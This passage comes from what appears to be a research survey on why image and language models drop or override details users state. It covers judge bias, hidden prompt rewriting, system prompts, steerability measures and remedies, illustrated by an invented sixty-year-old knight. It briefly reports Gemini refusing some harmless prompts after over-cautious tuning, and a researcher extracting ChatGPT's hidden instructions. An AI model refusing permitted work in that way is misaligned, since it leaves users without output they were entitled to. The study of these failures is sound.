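Most of these numbers depend on vision-language models to label the pictures, and those models were trained on similar data. A model that associates movers with men might label a woman in a picture as a man. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs in pictures of animals with one extra leg. They were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers were the usual number for the animal. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) likewise found that models' errors on edited pictures are often not random, although the models could generally answer the same questions about the originals.

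Likewise, a judge that miscounts legs may be unable to count them, or it may report the number it expects. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models solved examples before the question in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Examples don't change the model, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the skill. They used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 that contradicted expectations about leg counts, colours, the shapes of traffic signs, directions or positions.

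With 16 examples, accuracy on the contradictory pictures rose by 27.2 percentage points for the largest Qwen3-VL model and 15.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The smaller model counted altered legs correctly 4.2% of the time without examples and 35.8% with them.

Wang and colleagues also blocked the parts of the model's internal representation that encoded the animal's identity. This raised leg-counting accuracy across ordinary and altered pictures from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. This is good evidence that the model's expectations about the animal cause some of the errors. Counting skill matters too, since examples didn't reliably help the model count 8 to 16 plain shapes.

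Both IMPLICIT-Bench and CF-World use judges from the Qwen3-VL family, and neither reports giving them such examples. The risk depends on the attribute. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter model still correctly identified 70.0% of unexpected animal colours, far better than it did on leg counts. None of these studies measured the equivalent figure for gender or race.

The bias could also push the two benchmarks' results in opposite directions. In IMPLICIT-Bench, a judge that falls back on the stereotype would count successful pictures as overrides. Dai and colleagues hid the prompt from the judge, but their question still includes the role or trait, for example by asking what the picture shows about "fast and athletic". Such a hint might affect the judge, since in tests by Wang and colleagues, a sentence stating the usual number of legs lowered counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%.

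In CF-World, the judge model, Qwen3-VL, is told which unusual feature to look for and may report it where it is absent. Lei and colleagues noticed early on that it sometimes gave high scores to images that kept the ordinary appearance, so they instructed it to search for flaws. If some of that leniency remains, the true scores on altered scenes are lower than reported.

Human ratings only partly support the automated scores. Two people scored 1,000 of the CF-World pictures and agreed well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.85). On the explicit prompts, Qwen3-VL's agreement with their average was 0.70 and Gemini's was 0.58. In IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen3-VL ranked the stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures in the opposite order from the volunteers in 12 of 100 cases, and the second rating model did so in 16. The errors went in both directions. In one case, volunteers gave a picture of someone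 driving a golf cart at a resort 4.25 out of 5 for racial stereotyping, while Qwen3-VL gave it zero.

A second judge helps less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), people labelled pictures as right or wrong, including some that a vision-language model had picked as the best of 16. Three vision-language judges, one from a different family, shared a weakness in that they all passed far more of the wrong pictures among those picks than of the wrong pictures from another method. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that seeing the picture improved judges of written answers about it by less than 5%, though judging an answer is a different task from describing what a picture shows.

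Wang and colleagues had Gemini edit images to contradict an expectation, and two people checked every result without knowing what it was meant to show. This process provides the most useful evidence that doesn't depend on an automated judge.

| Requested change | Edited pictures that passed |
|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 50.6% |
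| Position of one object relative to another | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 36.4% |

Tigers are orange about as reliably as they have four legs, yet Gemini changed an animal's colour far more easily than its number of legs. The strength of the expectation can't explain that gap by itself. The checkers also rejected ambiguous or badly drawn pictures, and editing an existing image isn't the same as drawing a new one. Still, the results suggest that how hard a change is to draw matters a great deal, even when every request goes against a strong default.

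## Prompt rewriting and instructions the user does not see

Strong expectations and weak composition explain why an image model fails to follow the text it receives, but in many commercial products that text isn't what the user typed. In *prompt rewriting*, a language model rewrites or expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. A product may also use a *system prompt*, a set of hidden instructions that applies to every request. Either can introduce a default or remove a detail the user stated.

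### Why products rewrite prompts

Image generators rewrite prompts partly to improve picture quality. Ramesh and other OpenAI researchers found that image models followed prompts better when trained on long, detailed captions written by another model, and they used this method to build DALL·E 3. Few users write prompts like those captions, so ChatGPT filled in missing details when a request was vague, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains.

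Rewriting also lets developers apply their policies. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave people specific attributes. In an early trial, most of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures looked white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to describe a wider range of people. The Decoder published a system prompt that instructed ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender, and not to give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race.

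OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Early versions sometimes altered details the user provided, added people to a scene, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

Rewriting can also hinder users who know exactly what they want. The Decoder reports an experiment in which 1,891 people used DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 or a version of DALL·E 3 with automatic rewriting. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), their task was to reproduce target images. Rewriting removed nearly 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. The figure doesn't measure how often a rewrite contradicted what participants had written.

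### How a rewrite can change a detail

Suppose a user asks for "a fairy-tale portrait of a short knight, a woman of sixty with a hearing aid". The language model might turn this into "A seasoned female knight stands tall before a castle at sunrise, her long hair blowing in the wind." (Both prompts are invented.)

| User's prompt | Rewritten prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Female | Kept |
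| Sixty | Seasoned | Softened |
| Short | Stands tall | Replaced |
| Hearing aid | No mention | Omitted |
| No mention | Castle, sunrise, long hair | Added |

An image model that followed the rewritten prompt perfectly would still draw the wrong knight. The word "seasoned" can describe a woman of thirty-five, so the image model has to use its default for her age. The long hair doesn't contradict the user's prompt, but it could cover the ear where the hearing aid should be.

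An added word can also affect someone it doesn't describe. OpenAI tested a prompt for a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt called the man Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, and this stopped when OpenAI changed the word to "African".

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of real rewrites. Google's Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL·E 3 changed "an opposition politician in Australia" to "a generic politician" in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. The rewrite dropped "opposition", though a picture could hardly have shown that detail.

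### WORLDVIEW

Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a benchmark of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, to study rewriting on a large scale. It covers 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", from 14 areas of life. Each subject has one English prompt that names no place and 31 prompts that add a place and are written in a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

Urman and colleagues sent the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. All three return the rewritten prompt to developers. The team translated any rewrites that weren't in English, then analysed the full set in three ways.

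The first measure, *contextual markedness*, is how far naming a place moves the rewrite away from the rewrite of the plain prompt. If $e_0$ is the embedding of the plain prompt's rewrite and $e_c$ the embedding of the rewrite for place $c$, the score is

$$1-\cos(e_0,e_c).$$

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems (0.21–0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24–0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3. The rewriters' default version of everyday life was therefore closest to their American version. Language may have contributed, because the plain, American and British prompts were all in English. But it can't explain the whole order, since Germany had the third-lowest average, below Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

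A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because living rooms do differ between countries. The second measure, *cultural flattening*, tests whether a rewriter adds the same few things whatever the subject. Urman and colleagues took the words each system had added, removed place names and identified the words most distinctive of each place. The score is the average of two shares:

- *Prevalence* is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place.
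- *Spread* is the share of prompts whose rewrite contains at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5 with Swedish prompts, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every language and system. For these places, only 15–22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive, but one of the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of the rewrites.

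Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both shares to be high, but in an average, a high share can offset a low one. A prevalence of 0.20 and a spread of 0.90 average 0.55, the same as two shares of 0.55. The spread alone is better evidence than the average that a rewriter repeats itself.

For the third measure, *stereotyping*, the researchers used their own judgement to decide whether the 20 most distinctive words for each place matched familiar stereotypes. The words included snow, pine and birch for Finland, chalets and fondue for Switzerland, pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi for Mexico. Finland does have snow, but the rewriters added wintry details even to prompts about advertising, politics and family life.

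A genre name might affect rewrites much as a country name does here. A rewriter that puts snow in most Finnish scenes could also put a castle in most fairy-tale scenes, but WORLDVIEW has no genre prompts, so it doesn't test this. It also can't show how often rewrites override stated details, because most of its prompts state little besides the subject and the place.

### The same image model with and without the rewrite

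Stereotyped rewrites may not be the cause of stereotyped pictures, because language models and image models learn from similar data and could each produce the same stereotypes independently. To test whether rewriting affects the pictures, Urman and colleagues used the English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites to FLUX.2-dev and SDXL Lightning, two open image models with no built-in rewriting step, and kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described the pictures, and the table shows how often certain words appeared in its descriptions.

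| Place and word | Image model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "jack" (as in Union Jack) | FLUX.2-dev | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| UK, "jack" | SDXL Lightning | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK, "rain" | FLUX.2-dev | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | FLUX.2-dev | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Australia, "desert" | SDXL Lightning | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| India, "kurta" | FLUX.2-dev | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| US, "suburban" | FLUX.2-dev | 1.8% | 12.9% |

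Only the prompt text differed, so this is strong evidence that the rewrites caused the increases. India was a partial exception because the image models already produced bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

In a smaller test with prompts about Switzerland, the researchers separated the effect of rewriting from that of language. Rewriting an English prompt was enough to add lederhosen and fondue.

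The researchers compared the effect of the rewrites on two other image models, so the results don't show how stereotyped GPT-Image-1.5's own pictures would be without them. They also used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts, and ChatGPT may rewrite them differently.

### System prompts and demographic defaults

Hidden instructions can affect a picture even if no model writes a new prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) studies this in open image models that use a language model as the text encoder. Qwen-Image's encoder, for example, processes the user's prompt together with a system prompt containing an instruction to describe the colours, shapes, sizes and positions of objects. It then passes its internal representation, rather than a rewritten prompt, to the image generator.

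Their benchmark has 1,024 prompts, based on 256 occupations at four levels of detail:

1. The occupation alone, such as "a botanist".
2. The occupation with one attribute, such as "an Asian botanist".
3. The same person doing something, such as listening to music.
4. A long description that a language model wrote from the occupation alone.

The long descriptions sometimes added defaults of their own. "A cab driver" became a man with a weathered face, and "a credit analyst" became a woman in her late twenties.

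Park and colleagues had eight image models make ten pictures for each prompt, then used a vision-language model to label the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in them. The bias score runs from 0, an even spread across the categories, to 1. They excluded any attribute stated in the prompt, so the score measures the models' defaults but not whether those defaults override stated details.

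The four models with language-model encoders had higher bias scores on average than the four without. The two groups also differ in training data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect. Changing the system prompt within one model is a better test.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image's bias score | SANA 1.5's bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| None | 0.890 | 0.867 |
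| FairPro | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Removing system prompts lowered the bias scores by only about 0.01, although Park and colleagues present them as an important route for bias. Most of the bias must therefore come from elsewhere in these models.

They also had the language model write out text from its internal representation, and the demographic details in that text matched the picture 64% of the time. They don't report how often the two would match by chance. If the text and the pictures both usually depict engineers as men, they will often match even if neither influences the other.

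FairPro, their remedy, has the language model identify which stereotypes a prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. It is supposed to keep stated attributes and vary the rest. It made generation 5% slower for Qwen-Image and 23% slower for SANA 1.5, and scores on a general test of prompt following hardly changed. A fixed fairness instruction didn't work, and on the plain occupation prompts it raised the bias score from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA 1.5.

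Having the language model rewrite the user's prompt for fairness had little effect on bias in this test. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), however, a similar approach cut the stereotype score for "a photo of a felon" from 0.77 to 0.33.

Park and colleagues show examples in which "a male art teacher" stays male under FairPro, but they don't count how often FairPro preserves stated attributes. That count would be useful because trying to correct a default can override what the user asked for.

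### Gemini in February 2024

Google made this mistake with an image feature in its Gemini app. Three weeks after launching the feature, it stopped the app from generating pictures of people. The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained what had happened (*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, 2024).

Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, for example when a user asked for football players. According to Raghavan, this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Gizmodo (2024) reports that people were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by apparent refusals to show white people.

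Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. A user who asks for Vikings doesn't state a race, as the first request does, but the setting makes some races far more plausible than others, and Gemini's correction didn't take that into account. The developer added this default to counteract patterns in the training data.

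In its statement about the episode, Google mentioned only "tuning", which could mean additional training, hidden instructions, prompt rewriting or a combination. People sometimes treat the episode as an example of prompt rewriting, but the statement does not confirm this.

The evidence that OpenAI used rewriting for this purpose is clearer. Popular AI describes instructions that a researcher extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023, which told it to assign different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. In January 2024 a developer who had wanted to leave ethnicity unspecified complained that a prompt about a girl called Kate cooking with friends had come back with five different ethnic identities for the children.

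### What developers document now

OpenAI's current developer documentation, which covers models up to GPT-Image-2.5, says that a language model automatically revises image prompts. Developers can read the revision in the `revised_prompt` field. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewrite puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly. If the user wanted the cat to wear the scarf, the picture will be wrong even when the image model follows the rewrite exactly.

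Urman and colleagues report that users of the web interfaces don't see the rewritten prompts and typically can't turn rewriting off. They had also planned to test xAI's system, but around March 2026 the company stopped returning rewritten prompts even to developers.

Other documents are less specific. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 explains how the company blocks prohibited prompts and pictures, but not how the system chooses a person's race or gender when the prompt doesn't specify them. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's March 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator says the system should follow explicit user preferences.

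OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT‑4o's image generator as embedded in the language model itself. Such a system could lose a detail during internal processing, and no rewritten prompt would show the loss.

### Finding where a detail disappeared

When a finished picture lacks a requested detail, the language model that rewrote the prompt may have dropped it, so the omission alone doesn't show that the image model has a strong prior against that detail. If a user asks for a woman of sixty and gets a young man, the rewritten prompt is the first thing to check. If it doesn't mention her age or sex, the language model dropped those details and the image model filled the gap with its defaults.

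If the rewrite does mention the user's stated details, the failure happened later, but rewriting may still have contributed. Added phrases such as "gallant" and "on his first quest" would make a young man more likely. Where the image model accepts prompts without rewriting them, someone could test this by making many pictures from both the original prompt and the rewrite, then counting how often each shows a woman of sixty.

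This uncertainty affects some earlier results for commercial products. When Wan and Chang requested pictures of one person, DALL·E 3 usually drew women in jobs associated with men. The image model may do this by default, since OpenAI found that it tended to draw women. The cause may also be the instruction to vary gender within an occupation.

Rewriting can also hide an image model's weaknesses. Part of the commercial models' advantage at drawing the altered facts in CF-World could come from a language model that added detail to the prompt before the image model received it.

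The override rates for Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 in IMPLICIT-Bench are easier to interpret because both models can run without a separate rewriting step. But Qwen-Image normally includes its own system prompt, which may contribute to its failures.

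## Steerability and the methods that improve it

*Steerability* is how reliably a user can move a model's output to a chosen target, which is different from the range of outputs the model can produce. An image model may be able to draw a sixty-year-old knight even though users who ask for one keep getting someone younger. If the model draws the older knight in 2% of its pictures for a given prompt, a user who makes five attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing her ($1-0.98^5$).

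### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, express this distinction as a formula. Let $r^*_X$ be the user's rating of the best picture imaginable, $r^*_S$ the rating of the best picture the model can produce, and $r_h$ the rating of the picture the user ends up with. Then

$$r^*_X-r_h=\underbrace{(r^*_X-r^*_S)}_{\text{producibility gap}}+\underbrace{(r^*_S-r_h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

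Suppose the ideal portrait rates 10, the model's best possible portrait rates 9, and the user gets one that rates 5. The model's limits account for 1 point of the shortfall, and the other 4 come from failing to steer it to a better portrait that it could have made.

To measure the second gap alone, the researchers asked people to make a model reproduce a picture it had already generated, so the target was within its range. The study covered ten image models from 2022 to 2024, including DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It used 554 target pictures and 277 participants, who had five attempts per picture and could revise their prompt after each one. Other people judged the results.

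The judges said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the pictures and very satisfied with only 10%. In 62% of cases, the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the improvement came from having several tries. When a language model rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target or any results, the best of its attempts achieved 52% of the improvement that people did.

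In a smaller test, people used five language models to try to reproduce 118 restyled headlines without using the target's words. Judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results.

Judges compared whole pictures, so these figures don't measure how often a model overrides a stated detail. A user could fail by not mentioning the colour of a curtain, whereas someone who wants a short woman of sixty in armour would accept thousands of different pictures. Judges thought the prompt described the target better than the resulting picture did for 54% of first prompts and 62% of last ones. This is the closest measure of how often the model ignored a request, but users wrote those prompts while looking at the target, which probably raised both numbers.

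*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) defines steerability by distance instead. It scores a text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The *steering error* is $\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert_2$, the straight-line distance between the scores the user wants, $z^*$, and the scores of the model's text, $\hat z$. For example, a user wants difficulty changed to 0.8 and formality left at 0.3, but the model's text scores 0.8 and 0.7. If the other scores match, the error is 0.4, and all of it is a side effect, meaning a change the user didn't ask for.

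Texts that are hard to read are usually formal. Llama 3.3 70B's median error was 0.404 when a request followed this pattern and 0.535 when a request went against it, for example by asking for a text that was harder to read but less formal. A request for an unusual character similarly separates traits that usually go together, although this experiment tested only style.

Research on activation steering uses "steerability" more narrowly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the term includes how much an intervention inside the network changes the model's preference between answers, and how often it pushes that preference the wrong way. A model could score well on this measure and still be hard to control with a prompt.

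### How a good average can hide failures

Many tests of instruction following take their requests from real conversations, where, as Chang and colleagues point out, common requests crowd out rare combinations. An invented test of two models shows the effect:

| Request | Share of the test | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical knight | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| An unusual knight | 10% | 40% | 80% |
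| Average | | 92.2% | 92.6% |

The averages are almost equal, but users who want an unusual knight get the one they asked for twice as often from Model B as from Model A. If the test weighted both kinds of request equally, Model A would score 69% and Model B 87%.

An average also counts a request as followed when the model may have ignored it and produced a default that happened to match. In the IMPLICIT-Bench results from Dai and colleagues, Qwen-Image's average success across stereotype and anti-stereotype prompts is 38% for scenes with no default and 75% for scenes with the strongest defaults, even though the model overrides prompts most often in the latter.

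Scores that combine several requirements can also hide a missing detail. In *COMFYCLAW* (2026), a system that refines pictures automatically, a vision-language model splits the prompt into pass-or-fail requirements and rates the picture's overall quality out of 10. The final score is 0.6 times the share of requirements passed, plus 0.4 times the quality rating divided by 10. If the knight's portrait has five requirements, a beautiful picture (10 out of 10) that lacks only the hearing aid scores 0.88. A plainer one (6 out of 10) with all five details scores 0.84, though a user who asked for the hearing aid would probably choose it.

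### Describing a trait through what people can see

The easiest remedy is to add visible features or actions to the prompt, such as grey hair or a tournament the knight won forty years ago. In the odds model, each one is further evidence of her age. There is little direct evidence that this remedy works. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that guidelines for a character's behaviour work better than descriptive sketches. In the CF-World tests, replacing the names of objects with descriptions helped image models only slightly.

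The remedy requires a few more words and can introduce stereotypes. For example, a user who writes "stiff knees" to show that the knight is old also makes her frail.

The layout of a description seems to matter much less. Jun and colleagues gave five open models 211 character profiles, each written both as a structured list and as prose with the same content, and found little or no consistent difference in how well the models played the characters.

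General instructions are less useful than specific ones. In the same study, an instruction to stay in character raised Qwen3-8B's average score for immoral characters from only 18.9 to 19.7 and lowered its score for moral ones from 24.9 to 23.3. Le Jeune and colleagues reran 3,555 story prompts on 23 models with two fairness instructions. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" changed almost nothing, while telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced harmful associations. Those associations involved attributes the prompts left open, so the second instruction improved defaults, but its effect on stated details is unknown.

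Developers can also have a language model find a more familiar description for the image model to start from. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls the problem "prior dominance", where an object's usual appearance suppresses a rare attribute even though the model can draw each separately, as with a dolphin and thorns. In *ADAPT* (2026), a language model pairs each rare concept with a common one that guides the image model toward the rare one. Common concepts chosen by GPT-4o worked better than ones chosen by people. For the knight, the system might start with an older woman in a heavy coat and later replace the coat with armour.

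### Checking a draft against a list

Language models are much better at correcting faults that someone points out than at finding faults themselves. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten items that a good answer should satisfy. Without feedback, most models barely improved their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained 1.8 percentage points over five rounds. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, most large models passed more than 90% of the items by the fifth round, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

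The problems were mostly exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and law, so pointing out a failed item could reveal part of the answer. The improvement therefore overstates the models' own skill at revision. This matters less with a story, because the user has already stated every detail on the list. Telling the model that it left out the knight's hearing aid gives it no new information about the knight.

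Revising takes extra rounds of writing, and somebody has to check the drafts. An automatic checker can miss a lot, as the one in *Lost in Stories* did. A checker with a short list of specific questions may do better, but a user who cares about one detail can look for it themselves.

The same approach works for pictures if the system can edit them. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, had a vision-language model compare each picture with the prompt and choose whether to stop, edit the picture, return to the previous version or start again. They compared this with generating the same number of independent pictures and having the same model choose the best one. The table shows how often the final picture was entirely correct when the prompt combined seven concepts, such as objects, colours, sizes and positions. The last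 column shows the results of combining editing with two parallel attempts.

| Model | Generations or edits per prompt | Best independent picture | Checked and edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 16 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| Nano Banana | 12 | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 12 | 51.3% | 61.9% |

Editing helped most with complicated prompts because the system could fix one thing at a time, whereas a picture generated from scratch has to get everything right at once. For prompts with only one concept, the gains were between 0 and 4 points. The prompts didn't test stereotypes, and a checker with the same biases as the image model might accept a knight who looks forty when the prompt says sixty. Generating 12 to 16 pictures for every one the user keeps also takes a lot of compute.

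Selecting from several independent attempts can also improve steering in language models. Chang and colleagues picked the rewrite with the lowest steering error from up to 128 attempts by Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing from four attempts already beat a single attempt by any of the other models they tested, including GPT-4.1, but each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

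### Pictures as instructions

Some users can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. In a second study with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues replaced prompt revision with a choice of pictures. After the first prompt, the system showed two variations of the current picture, and the user chose one or kept the current picture. The researchers used reinforcement learning with simulated users to teach the system how different the variations should be.

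For targets made from ordinary captions, the last picture was closer to the target than the first 74.2% of the time, compared with 54.7% when users revised their prompts, and the average improvement was about twice as large as with prompt revision. The study used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, because the method needs access to the model's internal numbers. The method may also be a poor way to correct an override. If the first picture shows a young man, a few small variations may never lead to a woman of sixty.

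Reference photographs can specify a face or a device directly, but the evidence covered here doesn't show how often they prevent overrides. They helped Malik Afegbua with his runway pictures. Since features from a photograph can end up on the wrong person, as in the *MultiBind* tests, using one is probably safest when the picture has only one figure. The user also has to find suitable photographs and perhaps get permission to use them.

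### Better training and planning

Developers can make models more steerable by training them on fuller captions, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. In the user study by Vafa and colleagues, 52% of people's last prompts captured the target better than DALL·E 3's picture did, compared with 72% for DALL·E 2. The lower share is consistent with a benefit from fuller captions, but the two models differ in many other ways. Fuller captions might also help with attributes that people rarely mention, such as the race of a white baby, if the captioning model includes them. Users can't apply this remedy themselves because it requires retraining the model.

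*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checklist scores improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.4% and 6.9% over its earlier scores on two tests of instruction following. These are also averages, so they don't show whether the model got better at following unusual requests.

Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its steering error on difficulty and formality, and looked at unusual requests separately. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 the model had reached with the best of 128 attempts. The gap in side effects between usual and unusual combinations shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because usual combinations got worse (0.216 to 0.322). Unusual ones hardly improved (0.330 to 0.317), so the smaller gap was little help to people making unusual requests.

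Reasoning before drawing can also help, as it did for BAGEL on the explicit prompts in CF-World. However, the model has to generate extra text for each picture, and that text can leave out a detail from the prompt.

### Steering inside the model

Activation steering, which changes a language model's internal state directly, is a possible way to overcome a strong default. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared it with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, using a language model to score the answers from 0 to 100.

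| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

For a single trait, steering worked about as well as prompting, but for a whole character it worked much worse. It also cut the answers' average coherence from about 88 to 49 and roughly halved their relevance to the question. Some of this decline came from very strong settings, since both measures fell as steering strength increased. Steering could perhaps make the knight bolder, but prompting is a better way to establish that she is a knight.

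A more selective method applies the idea of context-aware decoding to characters. Jun and colleagues contrast the full character profile with a version that omits the immoral traits. This raised Qwen3-8B's score for keeping to immoral characters' profiles from 6.4 to 14.4, and Mistral Small's from 15.8 to 24.4. Scores for moral characters changed little. The method requires a second run of the model for each token. With Qwen3-8B, a safety checker also flagged 0.69% of immoral characters' lines, up from 0.30%.

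They also tested one model, OLMo 3.1, before and after preference tuning. The tuning lowered its score for keeping to immoral characters' profiles from 13.4 to 7.0 but slightly raised its score for moral ones. Preference tuning therefore seems to be part of the reason models play villains badly, so archetypes can't be the whole explanation. The decoding method has not been tested on harmless but unusual traits, such as the knight's age.

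For pictures and video, guidance normally strengthens the whole prompt, including the words that evoke the default. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, try to remove only the pull toward the default. A language model first rewrites the prompt with the usual alternative, such as "a tropical beach" for "a snowy beach". At each denoising step, the video model estimates the noise for the empty prompt, the user's prompt and this default prompt. If $\Delta$ is the ordinary guidance and $a$ the direction from the requested result toward the default, the corrected guidance is

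$$\Delta^*=\Delta-s\,\frac{\max(a\cdot\Delta,0)}{a\cdot a}\,a.$$

The strength $s$ rises from 0 to 1 during the middle of the process. If $\Delta$ were (4, 3) and $a$ were (2, 0), full strength would give (0, 3), the part of $\Delta$ that doesn't point toward the default.

On 400 prompts for rare scenes, the new method reduced the share of videos that reverted to the common scene from 47% to 31%. GPT-4o judged the videos, and no human judges checked the results. Naming the default in a negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid, left 44% of videos wrong and sometimes made them almost black, because it also suppressed what the two scenes had in common. The new method also suppressed shared content in 29% of its analysed failures. This could be a problem for the knight, since an old knight and a young one wear the same armour. The method needs three noise estimates per step instead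 of two, and its published examples are objects and scenes, such as a rainbow at night.

### The trial on IMPLICIT-Bench

Dai and colleagues tested prompt rewriting and embedding steering on social stereotypes, but only with neutral prompts such as "A mover helping with relocation". They therefore measured whether these methods change a default, but not whether the methods make a model follow a request it would otherwise ignore.

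The rewriting method used a language model to revise the prompt and make the picture less stereotypical. For the steering method, the researchers encoded a stereotype text and an anti-stereotype text, such as the prompts for a man mover and a woman mover, and added twice the difference to the neutral prompt's embeddings. They gave each method either the relevant stereotype or one retrieved from the benchmark's collection by a search, which found the right one 40% of the time. They also tried rewriting without supplying a stereotype.

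A picture scored zero if it no longer matched the neutral prompt. Otherwise it scored $100(1-b/5)$, where $b$ is its stereotype rating from 0 to 5. For example, a matching picture with a rating of 2 scores 60. The table shows the average scores for Qwen-Image.

| Method | Stereotype supplied | Stereotype rating | Pictures that match the prompt | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 3.39 | 87.5% | |
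| Rewriting | None | 3.01 | 76.4% | −0.8 |
| Rewriting | Retrieved | 2.85 | 77.1% | +2.9 |
| Rewriting | Correct | 2.60 | 80.4% | +8.6 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | Retrieved | 2.58 | 65.7% | +0.5 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | Correct | 1.99 | 67.5% | +9.5 |

Both methods reduced stereotyping, but they also made pictures less likely to match the prompt. Steering had a slightly larger overall gain than rewriting, even though almost a third of its pictures no longer showed the requested scene. Another steering method used freely written descriptions, such as a confident woman in a hard hat directing a team of movers. It cut the stereotype rating to 1.01, but only 23.2% of the pictures matched the prompt.

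The gains in the combined score depend on the judge. Qwen3-VL both wrote the rewritten prompts and scored the pictures. When another model, InternVL3, rated the stereotyping in a subset of 297 scenes, the stereotyping ratings still fell, but no method significantly improved the combined score.

Depending on the correct stereotype is less of a problem when a user asks for a woman mover, because the prompt already contains the missing information. But the best steering method needs that prompt to calculate its direction, so it can't replace asking. Adding the direction to an explicit request might help when the request alone fails, but the trial didn't test this.

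### Applying the methods to the knight

The best-supported approach for the tale is to state each detail, draft the story and then point out whatever is missing. Adding an action or a visible feature has less evidence behind it but costs almost nothing. The prompts could include these phrases alongside the original details:

| Detail | Addition for the tale | Addition for the portrait |
|---|---|---|
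| Sixty | "She won her first tournament forty years ago" | "Short grey hair and deep lines around her eyes" |
| Short | "She climbs on a crate to reach the saddle" | "The horse's back is level with the top of her head" |
| Hearing aid | "She switches off her hearing aid when the king begins a speech" | "No helmet, hearing aid visible behind her left ear" |
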